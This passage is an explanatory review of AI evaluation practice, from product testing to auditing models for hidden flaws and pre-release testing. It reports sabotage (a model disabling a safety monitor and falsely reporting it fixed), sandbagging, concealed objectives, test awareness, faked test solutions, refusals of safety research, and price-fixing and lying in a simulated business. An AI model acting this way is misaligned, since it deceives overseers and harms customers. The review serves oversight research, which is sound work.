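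Another 46.5% said their teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 40.4% had trouble testing a product after switching models. One interviewee said the hardest question was "What is a bug?", which recalls how users of EvalGen changed their criteria as they graded. The researchers emailed 12,878 people, and fewer than 3% replied. Many who didn't had probably never worked on such a product, since the researchers wrote to anyone who had contributed to a project containing language-model code. People with complaints may still have been more likely to reply.

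Practice may be changing, at least for coding agents. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams increasingly define their tests early and use them to steer development. It draws on 20 interviews from February to May 2026 and a survey of 80 practitioners. Coding suits this approach because a team can check an agent's code by running it, whereas an insurer may not learn that an agent's reply was wrong until a customer disputes a claim.

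Lyu and colleagues also describe teams that treated a test as the standard of correctness simply because it existed. The audits of SWE-bench showed how serious this mistake can be. A provider can also update a model and change an agent's behaviour when the team has changed nothing, so a custom test keeps some value after the first decision because the team can run it again. The survey respondents broadly agreed with these findings, but they were rating statements that the researchers had drawn from the interviews, and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

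### The results-actionability gap

Most teams in the 2025 interviews found it harder to use their results than to get them. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees described knowing that their product had done badly but not what to change, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

Some results were too vague to act on. A user told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's persona, instructions or reply length. Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause. A product may combine a search tool, a ranking step, a long prompt and a model, and any of these could have caused a low score. One interviewee's team measured "groundedness", or how well answers stuck to the customer's documents. When she asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that it would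 "monitor for trends".

That team had picked groundedness for its own product, so even a custom test can leave the cause of a result unexplained. A standard benchmark would probably have revealed even less about the cause, because it would have tested the model without the team's search tool and documents. With either test, the team learns how well the model performs and perhaps how it fails, but needs a further experiment to find out why.

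The insurance testers could run one without much work. Suppose they have 20 replies that misstate a policy. They could paste the correct page into each prompt by hand and ask the model again. If 14 of the new replies are right, the search tool is probably the main problem. If only two are right, a better search tool won't help much, and the testers should look at the prompt or the model.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend a more general version of this, changing one component at a time and recording the effect. They also suggest deciding before a test what the team would adjust if a component failed. They based this advice on teams that seemed to cope better and on earlier research. The advice is sensible, but they did not check whether other teams improved after following it.

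### GitHub's secret scanner

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a team that got much further with its results. GitHub scans code for secrets, such as passwords and access keys that programmers published by mistake. Many strings only look like secrets, so programmers waste time on false alarms. The team wanted a language model to filter out the false alarms without hiding real secrets.

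It used benchmarks and curated datasets to compare models and try out a first prompt, and then built a test set that resembled real code. Two measures mattered most:

precision = real secrets reported/all alerts reported

recall = real secrets reported/all real secrets

The team needed to measure both precision and recall, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the scanner raises 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are real. A filter that removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 194 of the real secrets leaves 234 alerts. Precision rises from 20% to 83%, while recall falls to 97% of the real secrets the scanner found. A filter that hid every alert would remove all the false alarms, but it would be useless because it would also hide every real secret. GitHub therefore limited how far recall could fall and rejected any version that exceeded the limit, regardless of its precision.

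Old records were not a reliable answer key. A programmer might dismiss an alert because it was false, but also because they had replaced the password or accepted the risk. The team reviewed important and ambiguous cases by hand. The insurance testers would face the same problem if they treated every undisputed reply as correct.

The team then sorted its errors by likely source, a form of error analysis. The table lists some of these sources, with equivalent errors for the insurer.

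| Source of error | What the team could change | Insurance equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The model judged the wrong string in the code | The prompt or the way it presents the input | The model answers about the customer's other policy |
| The input left out necessary context | The step that gathers context | The search tool misses the page with the exclusion |
| The answer key was wrong | The data | An employee's old reply was mistaken |
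| The same kind of case stayed ambiguous | The product's rules | The company has never defined "storm damage" |

The first error can't show up in a test where each example contains only one suspicious string, because the model has no wrong string to pick. The team noticed the error because its test set kept some of the distracting strings found in real code.

After each important change, the team reran the tests and compared the results with a baseline. It tested a new prompt and a new model separately before combining them, so it could tell which had made the difference. The final filter removed 95% of the false positives in the test set, and recall stayed within the limit.

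This is one of the clearest accounts of how a custom test can help explain why a system fails, but it is weaker evidence of how well the filter works. GitHub doesn't publish the recall figure or the size of the test set, and some of the gain may not carry over to new code because the team kept fixing errors it had found in its own tests. GitHub says the result justified an online experiment but did not prove how the system would behave in production. Reading errors and changing one thing at a time would also have worked with a standard benchmark, although the tidy examples in many benchmarks would have hidden some of the errors.

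### Production tasks in AlphaEval

One team's test can't show whether models generally do worse on companies' work than on benchmarks, so *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 tasks from seven companies. In one, an agent picks the cheapest set of circuit boards that meets a customer's requirements. In others, agents screen job applicants, write investment reports or calculate patients' visit dates in a clinical trial. The researchers worked with each company for about a month and usually revised its tasks three or four times.

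They ran six models in up to four commercial agent products. A blank cell means that they didn't test the combination.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | | 49.9 | |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | | |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | |

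Lu and colleagues see the best score, 64.4 out of 100, as evidence of a substantial gap between research benchmarks and production. But they give no benchmark scores for the same models, and the scales aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified when CAISI tested it. In Claude Code, it scored 71 on AlphaEval's software tasks, which is not dramatically lower, even though building or changing a whole app looks harder than fixing a bug.

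The lowest scores are also the hardest to interpret. No combination scored above 39 on screening job applicants. In one of these tasks, an agent picks six of 24 applicants and is scored on how well its choices match the company's own shortlist. If the shortlist also has six names, random choices would score 25 on average. A second recruiter might not have scored much higher than 39, but the researchers report no human score for comparison.

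AlphaEval is more convincing about the effect of the agent product. GPT-5.2 came last of six models in Claude Code but beat Gemini 3 Pro in GitHub Copilot. Opus 4.6 led in every product that ran more than one model, but its score varied by 11 points across products. A buyer who looked only at model scores would miss these differences. But evaluators could also run a standard benchmark in several products, so the finding supports testing the complete product, whether the tasks are custom or standard.

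Small gaps in the table may be noise. The researchers ran the best combination three times and report a 95% interval of 62.6 to 66.2, but that range covers one standard deviation either side of the mean. The usual formula for three runs gives about 60 to 69. The 11-point gap is probably real, but the 2.5-point gap between Claude Code and Cursor could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 also judged many of the tasks, and model judges tend to favour their own output. That bias can't fully explain Opus's lead, because Opus also came first on the procurement tasks, which the researchers graded mainly with programs.

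The companies' tasks exposed failures that a coding benchmark would be unlikely to reveal. When a customer's requirements contradicted each other, most agents invented a solution instead of saying that none existed. In investment reports, an agent might estimate a market's size at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion in another.

Building the tasks also taught people about the work itself. One company first described its need as converting Word documents into a data format. Meetings showed that the agent would have to identify the phases of a clinical trial, find the rules that trigger each visit, match them to the right fields on a form and check the result. The company knew its own work well, but had apparently never had to describe it step by step.

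### Daily use, live experiments and systematic tests

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work is worth doing. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that informal checks were "irreplaceable", and a researcher at an education company said the most important evaluation was "just individual designer vibing". But an engineer working on medical transcription argued that "you have to have the [evaluation] tooling in place" before building a feature. A data scientist at a large company lists what must not happen, turns each item into requirements, and then writes tests for them, so the team can tell from a failed test which requirement the product has missed.

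The two sides are closer in practice than these statements suggest. The researcher who praised "vibing" wrote down what he liked and disliked, turned his notes into criteria for a model judge, and made the final decision himself. The data scientist who wrote tests for each requirement had once shown his team a deliberately imperfect prototype so they would see its errors. Eleven of the 19 interviewees were trying to make their testing more systematic.

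Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Their interviews support this for the early stages, when a team doesn't yet know what to measure, but offer weaker support for relying on such checks later. One engineer said his team had ended up with "some sort of vibe, feeling" because it couldn't find a good method, which sounds more like a last resort than a preference.

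Daily use is a quick way to notice common faults, but a developer who tries 20 questions will probably miss a fault that affects 1% of replies, and may not ask the questions that customers would.

Live experiments use real customers and real questions, but they need a lot of traffic. If a new model reduced complaints from 5% of conversations to 4%, the insurer would need about 6,700 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Customers in the experiment may also act on a wrong answer, and they aren't always good judges of the answers they get. Someone who hears that a policy covers storm damage will probably be pleased with the reply, even if the assistant made that up.

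Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, all connected to the same startup accelerator. 63% had low confidence that each update improved their product, and 26% had high confidence. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The researchers link high confidence to having an established evaluation system, but their reporting categories already combine confidence with having such a system. Companies with these systems may also have more staff and money, and a confident team can still be wrong.

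A similar problem affects the 15 teams that deployed or piloted agents without a formal test set. They show that a company can reach either stage using expert review and live experiments. But Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had been deployed or piloted, so the sample excludes teams that tested the same way and failed. Many of these agents also work under tight limits, such as read-only access or required approval at important steps. An insurer can learn about a new model gradually if employees check every reply, but it needs to know much more before switching if the assistant answers customers directly.

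## Searching for a hidden flaw in limited time

A product team can't count the faults it misses. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors, who may be people, AI agents or both, to find it without knowing what it is. In these experiments, auditors did much better when they were told which behaviour to test for than when they had to discover it themselves. They also often failed when researchers had trained the model to conceal the behaviour.

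### The auditing game

Most of these experiments build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a form of sycophancy towards reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

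According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), teams identified the objective with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, or recurring patterns, many of which people can interpret. For example, one feature might be active whenever a text concerns AI regulation. The insurance testers can only send questions to the model, so they cannot use this method.

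Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four attempts involved one model with one objective. The game is hard to repeat with people, because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again and expert auditors are hard to recruit. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it, since researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like.

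### Three agents with different tasks

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company tested in 2025 on models with planted behaviours.

| Agent | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal in the model from the auditing game | Naming the goal | 13% of runs, or 42% when many runs pool their findings |
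| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named | The test separates models with the behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Broad prober | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for anything worrying | Bringing out the planted behaviour | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The evaluation builder already knew which behaviour to look for, while the investigator had to pick one goal out of countless possibilities, so these figures don't show that the evaluation builder was the best auditor. For the insurance testers, the investigator's task is like finding out what is wrong with the new model, and the evaluation builder's is like measuring how often it invents exclusions. The broad prober had help finding a behaviour, because a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

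The rates also measure different things. The investigator's 13% is a share of runs on a single model, while the prober's 7 of 10 is a share of behaviours, with a 95% interval from 40% to 89%. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the agent might do worse on a new model.

The investigator's main weakness was fixating on early ideas. Running many copies helps. If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one finds the goal. But somebody still has to test each proposal to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

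The evaluation builder failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. As with Bloom, the tests' success at telling models apart doesn't mean they measured rates accurately.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on more than one model. AuditBench is a standard benchmark, but it measures how well auditors find hidden behaviours. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

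The researchers made four versions of a model for each behaviour, 56 in all. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method directly penalised confessions.

An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools. The table shows some of the results.

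| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three methods without a second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
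| Conversations produced in advance by Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The second model made the difference because the agent used the tools badly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training.

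The Petri result illustrates that ready-made tests find some things and miss others. Petri ran its default scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents given summaries of the resulting conversations recognised a model that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

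Even good evidence didn't always lead an agent to the right answer. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the trick. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described exactly that, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

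The scoring was also generous. An agent could count as successful with nine wrong guesses and one right one, so real auditors would have to test all ten to know which was right.

### Searches that included harmless models

A team that knows its model has a flaw can suspect everything without being penalised for false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding game, in which one team prepared five models. Some deliberately did badly on certain tests, while the others were harmless but might have odd habits such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart.

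The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a model that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Someone flipping coins would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the team was worse than chance. But there is also no sign that 160 hours of expert work improved on guessing.

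Anthropic's auditors did much better in a later game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. In one simulated task, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the service was fixed.

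The five models did not differ significantly on standard capability benchmarks such as GPQA, so nobody could have identified the saboteurs from those scores. The researchers ran Petri with about 700 seed instructions, which produced about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who also does this work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual conversations, but the other two saboteurs' average scores looked much like those of the harmless models, which also behaved erratically. Its summary reports also left out the incriminating examples. Bowman found most of them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A team that built this custom evaluation but looked only at the averages would have missed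 two saboteurs.

The two games had very different results mainly because the flawed models behaved differently. Anthropic's saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they did, and a single deleted file or written statement of intent could expose them. In the earlier game, one team was trying to fool the other. Catching a model that makes deliberate but ordinary-looking mistakes would require comparing many results, and Treutlein and colleagues say they haven't seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

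### From a suspicion to a test

An experiment on medical models shows the difference between discovering a flaw and testing for it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained 32 statistical models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, and planted a flaw in 24 of them. Some of the flawed models underestimated the risk for a group of patients, for instance predicting 27% when the true risk was 50%.

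GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then audited each model three times by asking it for predictions. Astra's instructions were to list problems, with no mention of planted flaws. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), and a run typically took 16 minutes. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these kinds of flaw found all 24, but they could write it only because they already knew what to look for.

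The language model also made many other reports. Each run produced about 11 that the researchers could check, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model being audited. The audited models have only 25 inputs, and a language model can misbehave in far more ways, so the 96% is weak evidence of how often an auditor would find a flaw in a language model.

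These results suggest that testers should explore first, because they can't write a test for a fault nobody has thought of. They will come to suspect various faults, and many of these suspicions will be wrong. They can then use custom tests to find out which faults are real and how often each occurs.

The test needs fresh conversations, because the ones that raised a suspicion give an inflated rate. Suppose an assistant has 20 faults, each of which appears independently in 5% of conversations, and the insurance testers read 20 conversations. The fault they see most often will typically appear three times, which suggests a rate of 15%. They will choose that fault for further testing, and 200 new conversations will probably bring the estimate down to about 5%.

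A custom test can also be very small. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the whole sequence for a few dollars or less per behaviour. Their software collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out an unexpected behaviour. An agent then proposes explanations, edits the prompt to test each one and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

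In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model. A coding benchmark might have marked the answer wrong, but it would have needed a second version of the question to show the cause.

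The insurance testers could do the same without special software. If the model invents an exclusion in a conversation where the customer mentions another insurer, they could run that conversation 30 times with the remark and 30 times without it. If the error nearly disappears without the remark, the remark probably contributes to it, which hundreds of unrelated questions might not have revealed.

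Some suspicions are harder to check because the behaviour appears only in situations the tester hasn't thought of. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't.

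Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The proportion was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which had never appeared in an extensive search of the model. The tester still has to name the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

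### Planted flaws and natural ones

Success with planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, all of which had helped auditors find planted behaviours. They gave an agent a conversation that contained a naturally occurring behaviour and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate.

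Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, a tool may detect that word in the model's activity even though nobody has mentioned it. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the conversation, such as the names `max` and `min`. The tools picked up both the names and the error, but almost never the connection between them. This evidence concerns explaining a known behaviour, not discovering an unknown one. Also, a tester who can rerun the model doesn't need to predict the effect of an edit.

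An auditor's success rate also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that the training method often made a large difference to how easily the same tools could reveal a behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning and how often an auditor without access to its internals found the bias. Some planted flaws may even be harder to find than natural ones, because developers don't normally train commercial models to fool their testers.

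Naming a behaviour doesn't guarantee a reliable measurement either, because the result can depend on the auditor, as it did with Bloom. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), two automated auditors, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, got very different results for how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests.

In most of these experiments, the auditors also knew there was something to find. The teams in the original game could keep searching until they had a convincing answer, but the insurance testers may find nothing and not know whether to continue. Finding nothing is more reassuring if the search was good. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the new model has a serious hidden fault, and their search would find such a fault 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 23%. If the search would find such a fault only 22% of the time, about the average on the hardest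 AuditBench models, the chance falls only to 44%.

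## Testing before release on a fixed schedule

Evaluators who test a model just before release have to finish by a date the developer chooses. In published cases from 2025 and 2026, they could answer a specific question within days if they already had a test for it. They did worse when a model behaved in a way their tests hadn't allowed for, because they had no time to design new ones.

### The AI Security Institute's three tiers

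The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models on a fixed schedule before release. AISI's 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing, in which the institute uses the results of cheaper tests to decide whether to run more expensive ones.

| Tier | Work | What triggers it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests in many areas | A new model | A few days of testing, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
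| 2 | Prompts and tools adapted to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some open-ended exploration | Tier 1 suggests that a worrying ability exceeds that of earlier models | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | A large jump in ability or a worrying result in tier 2 | Several weeks |

In red-teaming, experts try to get a model to do something harmful or to defeat its safeguards. AISI says this provides deep insight, but experts can cover only a few areas and usually try each scenario once. Testing a model at all three tiers would probably take a month or more, so a developer that allows two weeks rules out the third tier in advance.

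The tiers spare AISI from assigning its experts to every model. However, AISI then relies on its least accurate tests to decide which models to examine more closely. Suppose the automated tests flag 70% of models with a dangerous new ability, and the second tier confirms 90% of those. AISI would catch at most 63% of the dangerous models, however good its experts are, because they would never see the ones that the automated tests missed. AISI lists such misses as an open question and says nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone. It also described the tiers as a work in progress.

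To save time, AISI prepares as much as it can before the model arrives. It designs and reviews its tests, decides how to analyse the results, and drafts the report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make. It also runs its automated tests on publicly available models from time to time. Although AISI designed these custom evaluations for its own questions, the earlier scores let it compare a new model with others, which is one of the main advantages of a standard benchmark.

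AISI can decide in advance how to carry out elicitation, but it can't finalize the prompts and tools until it has the model.

### A short look at Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, AISI spent three working days testing whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as an assistant inside an AI company. AISI found no sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of conversations, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

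Three days were enough for these results largely because AISI already had suitable scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes testing four other models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, on simulated research assignments. The question about refusals also came from earlier work. A previous pre-release audit by AISI had unexpectedly found that Claude models refused such tasks. Anthropic then built a narrower test for these refusals, which became a routine measurement before the next release.

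AISI cautioned that the model might still commit sabotage extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it would not be caught. Even 1,000 conversations without sabotage would be compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 0.3%. AISI had also tested a limited number of scenarios and no kinds of harm other than sabotage.

In later tests, AISI gave models conversations that already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Comparing models on prepared scenarios exposed this difference, but AISI doesn't know what causes it and says it needs to investigate further.

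Apollo Research, an AI safety group, had less success with Opus 4.6. It received early versions on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic had released the model by 9 February. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and the system card says its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

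More time might have helped Apollo, but the choice of scenarios probably mattered too. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, unprompted, in 2.3% of conversations, compared with about 11% for the two older models. But when AISI asked the models whether a conversation was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5, so its low rate of unprompted mentions is less reassuring than it seems.

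The same ambiguity came up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo also tested early. According to Transformer, statements about being tested appeared far less often in this model's outputs than in GPT-5.5's. The model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed them without mentioning them.

The most surprising behaviour reported by an outside tester of Opus 4.6 came from an existing benchmark, Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs ran the test, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 achieved the best result so far, but it also tried to fix prices with competitors and lied to suppliers and customers. After promising one customer a refund, it considered not paying because "every dollar counts". Andon Labs found that the model's worrying actions were more serious and more frequent than those of earlier models.

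The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the model that only its bank balance counted. The results don't show how it would treat customers under ordinary instructions. But Andon Labs, which had meant to measure ability, also learned something about the model's behaviour without building a new test.

### Questions that more time wouldn't answer

METR's tests of OpenAI models show that evaluators face constraints besides time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR used 170 existing tasks and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also checked whether the model would do better in other agent software, including OpenAI's own. Preliminary results suggested it wouldn't, but for technical reasons METR couldn't run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks.

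METR then looked at failed runs and found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original margin of error. Because METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, the correction was very unlikely to lower the time horizon. Excluding the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

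Some of METR's conclusions depended on assurances from OpenAI. For instance, the company told METR that it had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not verify this independently, and a few more days with the model might not have let it do so.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR's report doesn't mention how long the access lasted. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If future models misbehave less, METR will want to know whether they have improved or have learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional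 pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

Besides time, AISI says it needs several kinds of access, including a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular discussions with the developer's staff. Access can differ between companies. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not GPT-5's.

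### Singapore's pilot with real applications

Testing a finished product requires additional preparation. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot that produced 17 case studies in which outside testers examined organisations' applications. The teams spent so long deciding what to test and how that they had little time left to run the tests. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two used tens or hundreds of thousands.

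Many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. If an application answers correctly 80% of the time, a test with 300 cases has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. This is precise enough to show whether the application is broadly acceptable, but probably not whether a small change has improved it.

The testers' most common difficulty was finding or generating realistic test data that included unusual cases and attacks. Experts who could write correct answers were scarce. Ten testers had their own testing software, but installing it inside another organisation's network was hard at such short notice. Some testers couldn't see the steps inside an application, so they couldn't tell which component had caused a wrong answer.

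The pilot suggests that a team should include planning when it estimates how long a custom test will take. It doesn't show that the teams planned for too long. They may have learned a lot about the applications by deciding what to test, and more questions, badly chosen, would have been a poor substitute. The insurance testers can avoid some of this planning because they work for the company and can ask colleagues what a correct answer looks like.

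### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance mostly recommends starting with existing tests. In the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the first step for most evaluators is to survey public benchmarks, recording what each is meant to measure, reading some of its questions and checking whether it is saturated. Evaluators should then try a small sample to catch mistakes before paying for a full run.

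The guide covers only existing automated tests, so it doesn't show that reusing tests teaches evaluators more than building them. It deliberately leaves out how to build a new test, and it excludes propensity evaluations, red-teaming and human studies. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on abilities that software can score easily, and says automated tests are often best used alongside other methods.

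The guide takes three principles from AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks: results should be comparable, tests should reflect real use as far as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. For the insurer, a public benchmark gives more comparable results and costs less, but the company's own questions better reflect real use. Developers in Europe have less freedom to give up realism. The guide notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning their results hold in real conditions.

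AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports on discussions among the network's members, leaves open the question of what evaluators should do first when time is short. But the members agree that even evaluators with few resources should check their results, for example by reading transcripts.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises more practical advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA. It advises evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then to run light tests and look more deeply if these reveal something. If the insurance company will switch only to a model that is at least 5 points better, its testers need a test that can detect a 5-point difference. If the company plans to switch unless the new model has a serious fault,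 its testers should spend most of their time looking for faults.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says public benchmarks can be a starting point but rarely cover everything an application needs. It also advises evaluators to name failures that would be unacceptable however well the application does overall. If one of these appears even once, the team should fix it and test again. If the insurance testers see the application reveal another customer's medical history, for example, they don't need a precise error rate before acting.

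Carlos Mougan and colleagues have proposed a more formal way to choose. Their paper in *Science* concerns companies that must assess serious risks under the EU's AI Act, and several of the researchers work for the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains that it adapts proportionality, a principle of EU law, into three steps:

1. Suitability: does the evaluation provide enough information about the risk in question?
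2. Necessity: among evaluations that provide similar information, is there a less demanding one?
3. Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

Suppose the insurance testers want to know how often the new model misstates a policy. MMLU fails the first step because it contains no insurance policies. New questions and adapted customer questions would both pass. If they provide similar information, the testers would choose the adapted questions at the second step because they take less work. The third step helps them decide how many to use. Going from 200 questions to 1,000 would narrow the margin of error from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, but would require five times as much grading. If the company requires 95% accuracy and the model scores 80%, the larger test would be unnecessary because 200 questions are enough to show that the model falls short.

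The testers can follow these steps only if they know roughly what each test costs and how much they would learn from it. Mougan and colleagues therefore ask people who develop evaluations to document both and compare them with those of other relevant evaluations. The framework is also better suited to known risks than to exploration, because nobody can say beforehand how much they will learn from an afternoon of open-ended conversation.

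### Ten days, spent in different ways

Suppose the insurance company has two testers and ten working days. They could run a public benchmark on both models and then explore the new one, or they could write 200 questions and run them once. The third column in the table is for a team that wrote its 200 questions before the new model came out.

| | Reuse and explore | Build and run once | Test ready in advance |
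|---|---|---|---|
| Run a public benchmark | 2 days | none | none |
| Write and check 200 questions | none | 5 days | done earlier |
| Run the questions and grade the replies | none | 3 days | 3 days |
| Explore the new model | 5 days | none | 4 days |
| Follow up suspected faults | 2 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Write the report | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Margin of error for the share of correct replies | no fair estimate | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
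| Chance of picking the better of two close models | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of encountering a fault that affects 1% of policy answers | 95% | 87% | 99% |
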